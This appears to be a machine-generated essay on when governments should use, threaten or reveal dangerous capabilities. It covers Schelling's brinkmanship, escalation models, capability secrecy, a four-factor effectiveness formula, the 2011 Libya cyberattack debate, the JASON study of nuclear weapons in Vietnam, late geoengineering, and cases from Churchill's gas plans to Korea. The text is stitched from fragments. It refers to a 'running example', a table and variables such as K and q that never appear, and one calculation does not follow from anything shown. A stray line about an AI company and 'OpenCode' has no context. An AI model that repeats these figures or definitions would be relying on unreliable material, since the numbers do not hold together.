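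Schelling thought that missile submarines might be reassuring if both sides had them, because they are hard to find and their crews would not need to fire first in order to fire at all. He also showed that a disarmament treaty could be safer if it allowed more missiles. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile fired at it has a 50% chance of destroying one. If it starts with 200, the attacker needs just over 200 to bring it below 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Cheating on the treaty or falling slightly behind therefore matters less when the permitted forces are larger. Schelling called this example too specialised to be a strong argument for an arms race, but it shows that counting weapons is a poor way to judge how dangerous a confrontation is.

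*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be before a first strike is worthwhile:

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of disarming the other side, D is the destruction from its retaliation if that fails, and I is the fixed cost of acting. With I at 10 and D at 100, the prize must be worth about 22 units to justify acting if π is 0.9, but 1,000 if π is 0.1. The paper argues that fear of retaliation would not restrain a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), because the winner would dominate everyone else so completely that nobody could retaliate. This is an assumption of the model, not a result. A rival that already has nuclear weapons could still use them, or threaten to, before the race was over.

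### Competing in risk

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the war would also destroy the government making the threat. Schelling proposed threatening a *risk* of war instead. If a man in a rowing boat tells his companion to row or he will drown them both, she won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, she may row, because he could tip it over by accident.

Schelling used *brinkmanship* to mean deliberately creating a risk of war that neither side fully controls. He pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper, where either side might slip and drag the other down, rather than a cliff that one of them could choose to jump off. To raise the risk, a government has to do something that makes the situation harder to control, such as sending troops to a disputed border, and can't just announce that its readiness for all-out war has risen from 2% to 7%.

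When two governments take turns raising the risk of war until one gives way, the one that will accept more risk can win even if it is weaker. Suppose each would lose 10,000 units in a war. Neither would choose war over conceding, but a government that would lose 60 units by conceding should accept a risk of war of up to 0.6% to avoid doing so. One that would lose 100 should accept up to 1%. The first government should therefore give way once the risk passes 0.6%.

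In practice, neither government knows how much risk the other will accept. Robert Powell's 1988 model of brinkmanship treats a crisis as bargaining under this uncertainty, which makes bluffing possible. The less determined government may raise the risk to 0.3% in the hope that the other is even less determined, and the other may do the same. They can then slip into war at a level of risk that both thought acceptable.

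These early models gave military strength almost no role. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added a trade-off that leaders have faced in some crises. Using more force improves the chance of winning locally but raises the risk of nuclear war. In his model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be the more determined side. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can manage this trade-off if it has an effective conventional option that stays below the level of escalation it wants to avoid.

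Evidence from real crises has not settled whether any of this is right. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that studies have variously found nuclear weapons to have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on how crises end. It argues that the findings differ because there are four kinds of nuclear crisis, including brinkmanship, and each follows its own logic. That may be correct, but a decision-maker can use it only if she can tell which kind of crisis she is in before it ends.

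### Escalation that nobody chose

*Escalation* is a rise in the scale or intensity of a conflict, intended or not, as each side responds to the other. Brinkmanship works only because some escalation is unintended. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) describes several ways a conventional war could turn nuclear by mistake. A warning system may give a false alarm when officers are ready to believe it. Soldiers may misread a map and attack something they were told to avoid. One side may bomb radars or communications to protect its own aircraft, and the other may mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack and conclude that it is about to lose its ability to retaliate. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) adds that leaders under this much pressure may lose self-control and not act as planned.

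In Schram's model, the risk of nuclear war depends mainly on how long the conventional war lasts. A longer war leaves more chances for such a mistake, and evenly matched armies tend to fight for longer. For example, if the hazard of nuclear war is set to 0.2 and the pace of conventional fighting to 1, a war between equals has a 4.8% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. This falls to 1.8% if one side has a 90% chance of winning.

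An adversary that fears escalation may respond with a larger and faster attack, rather than with the restraint that Powell's results generally suggest. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly. The case fits his model, but governments also have ordinary reasons to end a revolt quickly. A government estimating K can't assume that a limited use of its capability will draw a small response.

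Openness can prevent some of these mistakes. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Schelling saw that this could protect both countries, because a country that isn't preparing a surprise attack gains from letting its adversary see that it isn't.

### When restraint invites an attack

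Holding back can also lead an adversary to attack. Suppose an adversary would gain 30 units by attacking, but would also lose 100 if the government responded. It should attack if it thinks the chance of a response is below 30%. If it put that chance at 40% before a crisis and at 20% after watching the government do nothing, the government's restraint has made an attack worthwhile.

The threshold calculation should include the harm from later attacks that withholding makes more likely. If withholding now adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a later attack that does 100 units of harm, it adds 10 units of expected harm. The threshold, which retaliation had raised to 58%, then falls to (35 − 10) / 60, or about 42%.

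Officials who want to act can always claim that their credibility is at stake, so it matters what the adversary would learn from restraint. If it knows that the government held back because the evidence was weak, it has learned little about what the government would do with strong evidence. The kind of restraint also matters. A reputation for not striking back is dangerous, but a reputation for not striking first lowers q in the adversary's calculation. Schelling quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, as saying that the Soviet Union would be less likely to attack if it knew that the United States would not attack first.

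Some governments try to deter an enemy without committing to respond, by keeping it unsure whether they will. Schelling thought this usually fails if the government keeps full control of the decision, because the enemy can guess that the government will prefer not to respond when the time comes. Stationing troops where the fighting would be is more convincing, because then the government itself isn't sure it could stay out.

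The danger of escalation can also weaken a threat's credibility. In Schram's model, a higher risk of nuclear war sometimes makes the defender less willing to fight, so it needs stronger conventional forces to make its threat believable. In other cases the same risk deters the challenger, and the defender can rely on weaker conventional forces. *Standoffs*, a chapter from a book by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, argues that nuclear weapons are poor tools for coercion, partly because they have little use in conquering territory.

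When both sides' nuclear weapons are safe from attack, neither faces pressure to "use it or lose it", but threats to use them may also become less credible. Each side may then feel safer starting a small war, because it is less likely to become a nuclear one. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) uses a simple model to predict when the paradox will hold. Real cases are harder to interpret. Scholars have debated whether the nuclear tests of 1998 prompted India and Pakistan's war in Kargil the following year, or whether the two countries fought in spite of them.

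### Revealing a capability or hiding it

A capability can't deter an adversary that doesn't know about it, but some capabilities stop working once the adversary finds out. For example, an enemy that learns its missiles can be disabled through a software flaw may fix the flaw. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States learned to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. When a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets did respond, and the Americans took years to recover even part of the ability. Telling an adversary about such a capability without proof may achieve nothing, because the adversary has good reason to suspect a bluff.

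The running example shows how much deterrence a government would need to justify revealing a secret capability. The calculation ignores retaliation and assumes that an attack is 50% likely while the capability is hidden. Using the capability against an attack leaves 15 + 40 = 55 units of harm, so the expected harm is 27.5 units. If revealing the capability lets the adversary counter it completely, an attack will do the full 100 units of harm, so revealing it is worthwhile only if the chance of attack falls below 27.5%. If the adversary can only halve the capability's effectiveness, the threshold is about 32%. If the adversary can't counter it at all, any reduction in the chance of attack is a gain.

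Green and Long (2020) make a similar prediction about long peacetime rivalries in *Conceal or Reveal?*. States are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it with another and doubt that the adversary can respond effectively. In their earlier article, they contrast two American decisions from the 1980s. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Americans kept it secret because it was valuable and the Soviets could probably have countered it cheaply. But after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that the Soviet government was lying. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul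 of their communications.

Green and Long tested their theory on one extended case, the Cold War hunt for submarines, and report that it confirmed their predictions. One case can show that a theory is workable, but not how often it would be wrong. In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, a published exchange, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate another danger, that the technology will spread.

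A government may be able to reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long believe that the United States did this with stealth aircraft, by letting the Soviets learn that the aircraft were effective while feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, favours this kind of partial disclosure and adds that secrecy can harm the capability itself, because people who can't practise with a weapon in realistic conditions may use it badly. Secrecy can also keep a capability out of the plans of the officials who would need it in an emergency. In American war games, according to Green and Long, players may learn only that a secret capability exists and have to trust that it will work.

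In an emergency, the adversary has less time to develop a countermeasure, so the side revealing a capability loses less by doing so. But the adversary also has less time to check that the capability is real, which weakens the case for revealing it. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), warns that without better planning, revealing a capability in mid-crisis will "fall flat—or worse, trigger unintended consequences".

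Those consequences depend on what the capability threatens. If a government reveals that its own weapons would survive an attack, it gives its adversary a reason to hold. If it reveals that it can find the adversary's submarines or cut the adversary's leaders off from their nuclear forces, those leaders learn that their weapons might not survive. In the two-government example, the adversary's loss if it holds and is struck then rises from 85 back towards 100, which lowers the level of suspicion at which it should strike first from 80% towards 50%.

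## Would the capability work in the time available?

Retaliation raises the threshold probability by increasing K, the harm that results from use. Low effectiveness, e, also raises the threshold, and officials can easily overestimate e. They may rely on a weapon's success rate in tests, although it could fail during an emergency in several ways that the tests don't measure.

### Four links in a chain

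A capability has to be ready when the government decides to use it. It then has to reach its target and work as designed, and its effect has to come soon enough to matter. Effectiveness is the product of four probabilities:

e = Pr(ready) × Pr(reaches the target) × Pr(works as designed) × Pr(in time)

Suppose these are 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.45. None is very low, but multiplied together they give an effectiveness of only about 0.2, a third of the 0.6 in the running example. The threshold rises from 25% to 15 / (0.2 × 100), or 75%. If there is also a 20% chance of the retaliation described earlier, K is 35 and the threshold becomes 175%. No probability can be that high, so the government should hold back even if it is certain of the threat.

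An analyst has to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded, because steps often fail together. A storm that keeps aircraft from reaching a target may also spoil their aim. An analyst who uses the average accuracy across all weather will count the storm twice and underestimate e.

The 75% threshold also assumes that use does its full harm whichever step fails. If the capability turns out not to be ready, nobody has fired anything, and there may be no harm. K would then apply only 80% of the time, which lowers its expected value to 12 and the threshold to 60%. A missile that misses is worse than one that never launches, because it can provoke retaliation without doing any good. But a capability that isn't ready can also do harm if the government spends hours on it that it needed for something else.

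Because the probabilities multiply, the lowest one usually offers the most room for improvement. If the government made sure its capability was ready, e would rise only to 0.25. If it instead doubled the chance of acting in time to 0.9, e would rise to 0.4 and the threshold would fall to about 37%.

### Getting ready: Libya in 2011

In March 2011, shortly before American-led air strikes on Libya, US officials debated whether to open the campaign with a cyberattack. Schmitt and Shanker reported in *U.S. Debated Cyberwarfare in Attack Plan on Libya* (2011), a New York Times article, that the aim was to stop Libya's early-warning radars from passing information to the missile batteries that threatened NATO aircraft. Officials said they were confident they could confine the attack to Libyan networks, and that it had a good chance of disrupting the air defences. A central reason for rejecting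 it was that it might not have been ready in time, because government forces were about to overrun the rebel city of Benghazi.

Such an attack takes a lot of preparation. The attackers have to study a network of radars, communications and missiles, find a way in, and then write and insert code that will disrupt it. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared the search to "fumbling around in the dark until you find the doorknob".

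The lawyers weren't ready either. The War Powers Resolution, a Vietnam-era law, requires the president to report to Congress when he sends forces into "hostilities", and limits such deployments to 60 days unless Congress authorises them. It does not define hostilities, and officials could not settle whether an attack made entirely of code would count. They could have worked on this question before the war, just as an AI company could have checked OpenCode's identity before the hackers arrived.

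Some officials also feared setting a precedent for Russian or Chinese attacks, which would add to K. Some did not want to reveal American techniques over what they saw as a minor threat. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, revealing those techniques is a loss of future value.

The United States also had an alternative, and it hit the radars and missiles with aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. Officials can't use the threshold to choose between two capabilities, so they have to compare their net gains. Suppose the government in the running example is certain of the threat. With e at 0.2, its special capability prevents 20 units of harm and causes 15, for a net gain of 5. If an ordinary weapon would have a net gain of 10, the government should use that and save the special capability for an emergency in which ordinary weapons would fail.

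American officials made similar choices about other targets. For the raid that killed Osama bin Laden that May, planners suggested a smaller cyberattack to stop Pakistani radars from spotting the helicopters. Officials turned it down and sent helicopters designed to evade radar. *Offensive Cyber Operations and America's Grand Strategy Mistake* (2014), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, describes how the Pentagon and the National Security Agency planned cyberattacks on the Syrian government in 2011 and President Obama rejected them. The New York Times speculated that he doubted their usefulness and feared retaliation.

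The Libyan evidence comes mostly from anonymous officials describing secret techniques, so outsiders can't check how far from ready the attack was. The decision may never have been close. Schmitt and Shanker describe an intense debate, but add that officials rejected the idea before it reached the senior political levels of the White House. In *US weighed cyber attack in Libya war* (2011), a defence official told the news agency AFP that the administration was never "close to pulling the trigger".

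### Finding the target: nuclear weapons in Vietnam

The United States had only a handful of nuclear weapons in the first years after 1945, but it had plenty ready during the Vietnam War. At a party in 1966, the physicist Freeman Dyson, a member of JASON, heard a senior officer say that it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time". Dyson (2003), in *What is JASON?*, recalled that he and his colleagues could not tell whether the officer was joking, so they wrote a study in case he was serious. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, people at the Pentagon also talked repeatedly that year about using nuclear weapons to block the Mu Gia Pass, on the Viet Cong guerrillas' main supply route.

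In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) assumed that the United States would strike only military targets in the area of ground fighting, that it would avoid killing civilians as far as practicable, and that the war would stay within the region. In the first half of the study, they also assumed that nobody would reply with nuclear weapons. These assumptions leave out some of the worst risks of using the weapons, which makes the study's doubts about their military value more persuasive.

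Nuclear weapons could quickly have put North Vietnam's ten working airfields, which were ideal targets, out of action. Bridges were also good targets, though accurate conventional missiles might soon have done almost as well against them. Missile sites were vulnerable until the enemy learned to scatter and hide its launchers. Nuclear weapons could even have destroyed the Viet Cong's deep tunnels, but someone would first have had to locate the tunnels to within a few hundred feet, in base areas of about 1,000 square miles each. Fallout from the many explosions needed could have reached Saigon or Cambodia.

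Troops were the hardest to hit because they moved in small groups under forest cover. In an American exercise, a plane searching at 180 knots found no targets in eight sorties over infantry, artillery, trucks and the like. A slower plane found 31%. If the capability in the running example had a 31% chance of reaching its target, e would fall to about 0.08. Using it would then prevent 8 units of harm and cause 15, even if the threat were certain.

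War games gave very different estimates of how many soldiers the weapons would kill. In two games at the Research Analysis Corporation, which studied the question for the US Army, each strike caused about 100 casualties on average. In a game at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, 208 weapons killed 140,000 soldiers in 30 days, or almost 700 per weapon. Dyson and colleagues thought RAND's estimates were probably ten times too high, mainly because its players did not let the enemy adapt. In RAND's game, an army of 310,000 invaded through mountain passes within a few days, whereas the real North Vietnamese army spread such movements over months.

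A capability's effect has to last long enough as well as come soon enough. Nuclear weapons could also block forest trails by knocking down trees, but only once, because the fallen trunks would shelter people from later blasts. Dyson and colleagues guessed that a worker could clear ten feet of trail a day, and thought this was probably too low. At that rate, after several hundred large explosions, 50,000 workers could reopen a substantial share of the trails in a month or two. A month's delay might decide a short battle, but this war was likely to last for years.

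Fallout could not close the trails for long either. To keep a 100-mile front contaminated for a year, the United States would have to set off weapons with a fission yield of at least 130 megatons. A soldier walking across it would receive about 40 rem of radiation, too little to stop him. People living 200 miles downwind could receive ten times that dose over the year, which would kill many of them.

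Keeping the supply lines closed would therefore take constant strikes. American aircraft had flown more than 28,000 attack sorties against North Vietnam in a year, and a RAND study had found that one nuclear weapon was about as effective as 12 sorties. From this, Dyson and colleagues estimated that an equivalent nuclear campaign would need about 3,000 weapons a year. Even then, porters and bicycles would get supplies to the Viet Cong.

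### The same calculation in reverse

Dyson and colleagues then worked out what the enemy could do with nuclear weapons. American forces occupied 14 large bases, which contained about 70 targets, each a mile or two across and packed with troops, aircraft or supplies. One or two ten-kiloton weapons would destroy each target. Dyson's group assumed an effectiveness of 0.5 per weapon to allow for capture, malfunction and wasted shots, and concluded that 150 weapons would be enough for a crippling blow.

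Dividing by 0.5 gives enough hits on average but does not guarantee a hit on every target. If the Viet Cong had aimed two weapons at each target and half had failed at random, about a quarter of the targets would have survived, but American forces would still have been crippled. The Viet Cong would have needed far fewer weapons than the United States because American bases were large and stayed in one place, while the Viet Cong were scattered and kept moving.

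The enemy's weapons had to pass through the same chain, and they might have failed at the first step. The Nautilus Institute's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in 1966* points out that the Soviet Union, the most likely supplier, probably had no portable nuclear weapons at the time. Dyson and colleagues had admitted that little was known about this, but they were sure the Soviets could build some. Their study estimated that porters would need several months to carry 50 to 100 weapons into South Vietnam, so a heavy attack would come three to six months after the first American strike. It also estimated that just one explosion at each of three bases would kill about 5,000 Americans, equal to a year's casualties at the time.

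The United States could have protected much of its bases for about 10% of what it had invested in them. But shelters take time to build and are easy to see, and an enemy who saw them would have concluded that the Americans expected nuclear weapons to be used.

Four men spent a total of three man-months on the study, which they called only a beginning. One of them, the physicist Steven Weinberg, opposed the idea from the start. Weinberg (2003), in *Making the Case Against Calamity*, wrote that the analysis was honest but that its conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning". He would not have helped to write it if he had expected different ones. That is a good reason to check the assumptions that favoured his side. The weakest is the supply of portable Soviet weapons, but the doubts about American strikes do not depend on it.

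Nobody has shown that the study changed a decision. Levi (2003), in *JASON's Tactical Lessons*, says the government shelved the nuclear option after receiving the study. But Dyson remembered no official reaction, and Weinberg never learned whether anyone had seriously considered using the weapons.

### Arriving too late: cooling the planet

A capability can work as designed and still come too late. For example, an AI model may find a software flaw, but attackers may exploit it before users get the patch. *Stratospheric aerosol injection* is a proposal to cool the Earth by releasing particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Some people think of it as an emergency measure to hold in reserve in case warming becomes intolerable.

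Pflüger, Wieners and colleagues (2024), in *Flawed Emergency Intervention*, tested this idea in a climate model under very high greenhouse gas emissions. They ran the model to 2100 without injections, then with injections from 2020 that held warming at 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. In a third run, injections began abruptly in 2080 and brought warming back down to 1.5°C.

| | No injection | Injection from 2020 | Injection from 2080 |
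|---|---|---|---|
| Surface temperature | Keeps rising | Stays near 1.5°C | Falls quickly, at first below 1.5°C |
| Heat in the deep ocean | Builds up | Builds up more slowly | Stays close to the level without injection |
| Strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation | Roughly halves | Falls much less | Stops falling but stays weak |
| Deep convection in the North Atlantic | Stops by about 2060 | Continues in the east, mostly stops in the west | Does not recover, apart from one year in the east |

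The overturning circulation carries warm water north through the Atlantic. Deep convection is the sinking of dense surface water in the far north, and water is denser when it is colder or saltier. In the model, the surface water had become much less salty by 2080, and the weakened currents were bringing in less salt to replace what was lost. The late injection made the water colder, but each further degree of cooling added less density than the last, so the water still did not sink.

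The late injection therefore looks more or less effective depending on which harm it is meant to avert. The value of e is close to 1 for surface temperature but much lower for sea-level rise, because water expands as it warms and the deep ocean keeps its heat.

The late run covers only twenty years, so it can't show whether the ocean would eventually recover. Pflüger and colleagues also used a single model with fixed ice sheets, and deep convection does not shut down in every climate model. Their injections followed one fixed pattern, which could not correct temperature differences between the hemispheres. They chose an extreme case, reasoning that if abrupt cooling can't easily reverse changes in the ocean, slower cooling probably couldn't either.

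They conclude that preventing these changes is more feasible than reversing them, and that early injection may be beneficial. But starting in 2020 rather than 2080 means sixty more years of injections, and the simulations do not show whether the ocean benefits outweigh the side effects or the ethical objections. Pflüger called relying on geoengineering "in a way, madness" in an American Geophysical Union press release, *Emergency atmospheric geoengineering wouldn’t save the oceans*.

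### Acting before the emergency is visible

If a capability takes a long time to work, its holder may have to use it before it is clear that there is an emergency. Suppose the threat in the running example is 50% likely to be real. If the government acts now, it has a 0.9 chance of being in time, and e is 0.4. If it waits until it is certain, that chance falls to 0.45 and e to 0.2. The expected reductions in harm are:

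Act now: 0.5 × 40 − 15 = 5 units

Wait for certainty: 0.5 × (20 − 15) = 2.5 units

The government should act now, even though the threat has a 50% chance of being a false alarm. With these figures, acting now is better whenever the threat is more than 43% likely to be real.

The government may do better still by preparing the capability early and deciding later whether to use it. Suppose preparation ensures that the capability is ready and doubles its chance of being in time, even if the government waits until it is certain the threat is real. Effectiveness is then about 0.5, and using the capability against a real threat gains 35 units instead of 5. If the threat is only 10% likely, preparing is worth up to 3 units, while using the capability immediately without that preparation would cause a net harm of 11 units.

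Preparing in advance also carries risks. To be ready for Libya, American hackers might have had to break into its air-defence network in peacetime. If the Libyans had discovered the intrusion, they could have fixed the weakness that allowed it, or taken it as a sign that an attack was coming.

Preparation also can't speed up a physical process. A fleet of aircraft already loaded with aerosols could start cooling the surface within days of an order, but the deep ocean would take as long to respond as it would without the fleet waiting. The only way to deal with that delay is to start earlier, whether with aerosols or by cutting emissions.

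People who want to use a capability can always claim that the emergency will become visible only when it is too late. They should have to show how much less effective the capability would be if they waited, as Pflüger and colleagues did by comparing two starting dates.

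## What did governments do when they had the choice?

Historians can often read the advice that leaders received before they chose, but they can't rerun an emergency the way Pflüger's group ran the same century three times to compare the results. The records are unusually full for five episodes between 1944 and 1954, one involving poison gas and four involving nuclear weapons. The government used its weapon in only one of the five.

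### Churchill and poison gas, July 1944

In June 1944 Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London, and British leaders expected larger V-2 rockets to follow. Britain had promised not to use poison gas unless an enemy used it first. On 6 July the prime minister, Winston Churchill, asked his chiefs of staff to study whether to break that promise. He wrote that he would use gas only if it was a matter of life or death, or would shorten the war by a year. *Churchill's plans 'to drench Germany with poison gas' and anthrax* (Harris and Paxman, 2011) also quotes his warning: "if we do it, let us do it 100%".

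Churchill thought that Germany had held back from using gas only because it feared retaliation. He concluded that "what is to their detriment is to our advantage" (quoted in Lewis, 2013, *Churchill and Gas*, a letter to The Times). That doesn't follow, because a gas war could leave both sides worse off, just as both governments in the earlier table lose 80 units if both strike.

The chiefs replied on 26 July that starting chemical warfare would be counter-productive. They expected Germany to retaliate with gas against London and Allied troops in France, and doubted that gas would be decisive. In terms of the threshold rule, K was too high and e too low. The planners also considered anthrax bombs, but Britain would not have enough for a sustained attack before mid-1945. Churchill gave way on 29 July but was not convinced. He complained that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors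 at the same time", and asked to return to the question when things got worse.

A journalist had credited a taboo with stopping Churchill. Lewis, a British MP who has written a study of 1940s military planning, replied that military objections stopped him, not moral ones. The chiefs gave only military reasons, which supports this. But Churchill had asked for a study "in cold blood", and Lewis himself says that the report left out all moral considerations, so it can't show whether the people who wrote it had moral objections.

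Britain might have chosen differently in a worse position, because a larger threatened harm, L, lowers the threshold for using a weapon. In June 1940, when a German invasion seemed likely, the head of the army, Sir John Dill, proposed using gas whether or not Germany did, according to The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay*. By July 1944 the flying bombs were killing Londoners, but Britain was winning the war.

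### Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945

By the summer of 1945 Japan was losing the war but had not surrendered, and American forces planned to invade its southern island of Kyushu on 1 November. Defenders of the atomic bombings later claimed that an invasion could have caused from hundreds of thousands to a million American casualties. Historians still argue about how inflated those figures were. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) collects the documents they use.

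Officials and scientists discussed at least five options. The United States could bomb a city without warning, warn Japan first, or demonstrate the bomb somewhere uninhabited. It could also soften its demand for unconditional surrender by promising that Japan could keep its emperor, or wait for the Soviet Union to enter the war.

A group of Chicago scientists led by the physicist James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb over a desert or a barren island, because they feared that a surprise attack would make it much harder to agree on international control of nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016) quotes their suggestion that the bomb could still be used on Japan after the demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

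The Franck group's report went to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, on 12 June, though the Atomic Heritage Foundation says it is uncertain whether he ever saw it. Four days later his scientific advisers rejected the idea of a demonstration, writing in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They added that they had no special competence in political, social or military problems. Whether a demonstration would persuade Japan's leaders to surrender was a political question, so by their own account the advisers were poorly placed to answer it.

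They had practical reasons for doubt. A bomb might fail during a demonstration, and the United States had almost none to spare. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists two weapons for 1945.

Several senior officials were uneasy about the plan. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, worried that careless use of the bomb might bring condemnation. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, wanted to warn Japan first. Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Tokyo, told President Truman that failing to clarify the emperor's position would prolong the war and cost many lives. A draft of the declaration that the Allies issued at Potsdam in July included a promise about the emperor, but the final text omitted it.

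Meanwhile, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables. The cables showed that Japan wanted Soviet help to end the war, but that its foreign minister still rejected unconditional surrender. Historians have used them to argue both that Japan was close to surrender and that it was not.

The Soviet option also had influential supporters. The Association for Asian Studies' *Learning from Truman's Decision* quotes Marshall's advice that Soviet entry might be the decisive push towards surrender. Truman wrote in his diary on 17 July that Stalin would join the war by 15 August and that this would finish Japan, but he used the atomic bomb without waiting to see whether it would.

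The historian Gar Alperovitz argues that Truman had workable alternatives and used the bomb largely to intimidate the Soviet Union. Barton Bernstein argues that Truman inherited President Roosevelt's assumption that the United States would use the bomb when it was ready, and never questioned it. Robert Norris describes Truman's choice as "a decision not to override previous plans". The documents fit Bernstein's and Norris's accounts better. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told Truman in April that Japan had always been the expected target. The committee on atomic policy recommended an attack without warning before it could have seen the Franck group's report, and reaffirmed that advice on 21 June. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that neither the committee nor its scientists seriously considered the Franck group's proposals for international control. Stimson did see the bomb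 as a "master card" in dealing with Moscow, but that does not show that the United States used it for that reason.

The attacks on 6 and 9 August had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August, and the emperor decided in favour of surrender on the night of the 9th. Because these events happened within four days, nobody can measure how much each shock contributed to his decision.

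In this case the government had in effect decided before the emergency. Officials spent far more effort on which city to bomb, and how, than on whether to bomb one. Different people raised the alternatives at different times, and apparently nobody compared them all in a single paper.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For the next four years only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its leaders feared a war with the Soviet Union, whose army was much larger than any in Western Europe, and they knew that the monopoly would end. The Department of Energy's figures show how little there was to use at first:

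| Year | Nuclear weapons in the US stockpile |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1952 | 841 |
| 1953 | 1,169 |
| 1954 | 1,703 |

The early figures overstate how many bombs were ready to use, because they include unassembled ones. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947-1997*, an official history, says that in June 1946 the United States had parts for nine bombs. A trained team of 39 specialists needed more than two days to assemble one, so a single team would have taken almost three weeks to assemble them all. The military could not assemble them on its own authority. Battle notes that in 1947 Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that would have delivered the weapons, had 22 suitable aircraft and no access to the bombs, which a civilian commission controlled.

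Secrecy made planning worse. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* reports that military planners drew up an early war plan without knowing how many bombs existed, and assumed there were plenty. There were only nine, and the plan allowed for losing up to 35% of the bombers, which would have left about six bombs to reach their targets. The military estimated that it needed around 400. Truman apparently did not know how few bombs there were until 1947, and someone who was present when he found out recalled in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) that he looked "grim and gray".

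The argument for preventive war, a version of "use it or lose it", was that if war with the Soviet Union was coming anyway, the United States would do better to fight before its enemy had the bomb. Gentile writes that the idea became widespread after 1945, but American leaders were often cryptic about it because it meant striking first, which went against a powerful national ideal.

Some people outside government spoke more openly, though not always clearly. Scholars still disagree about what the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed between 1945 and 1948. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* replies that he wanted only to threaten war, to make the Soviet Union give way without one. The two positions are closer than they sound, because if the Soviet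 government had refused, Britain and its allies would have had to attack or admit they were bluffing.

The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Calls for preventive war then grew louder. In 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should consider starting a war for the sake of peace, and the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for offering to carry out an attack. Time's *Background For War* reported that Truman had "effectively, and prudently" muffled such talk.

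*Historical Trends on Preemption* puts a strong moral aversion to starting wars first among the reasons the United States never attacked. The secretive language that Gentile describes is some evidence of this aversion, since people have little reason to disguise a proposal that their audience would accept. The paper also cites the diplomat George Kennan, who thought Stalin far less reckless than Hitler. If he was right, p, the probability of the threatened war, was too low to justify a preventive one. Truman also had doubts about the weapon itself. In July 1948, while Soviet forces were blockading West Berlin, he told advisers that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women and children, according to the journal of David Lilienthal, the head of the civilian commission. Truman supplied the city by air rather than use the bomb.

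But at first, moral objections were hardly needed to rule out an attack, because it would probably have failed. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. NSC 68, a strategy paper that officials sent to Truman in April 1950, rejected preventive war because it predicted that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The United States had lost its atomic monopoly by the time its arsenal was large enough to make preventive war plausible.

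### Korea, 1950 to 1953

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 and nearly conquered it. American-led forces drove the invaders back, but in November a large Chinese army attacked and forced a long retreat. Truman now faced the possible destruction of an American army. He could use atomic bombs on Chinese troops in Korea or on bases and cities in China, threaten to use them, or keep fighting with conventional weapons.

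Truman's advisers doubted that the atomic bomb would help in Korea. In November 1950, Paul Nitze, who led policy planning at the State Department, reported that troops would seldom gather in large enough groups to make good targets. He added that bombing Chinese cities would kill many civilians and might bring the Soviet Union into the war. His colleague John Emmerson warned that even if an atomic attack did no more damage than a conventional one, the world would react very differently. He wrote that people in Asia saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning".

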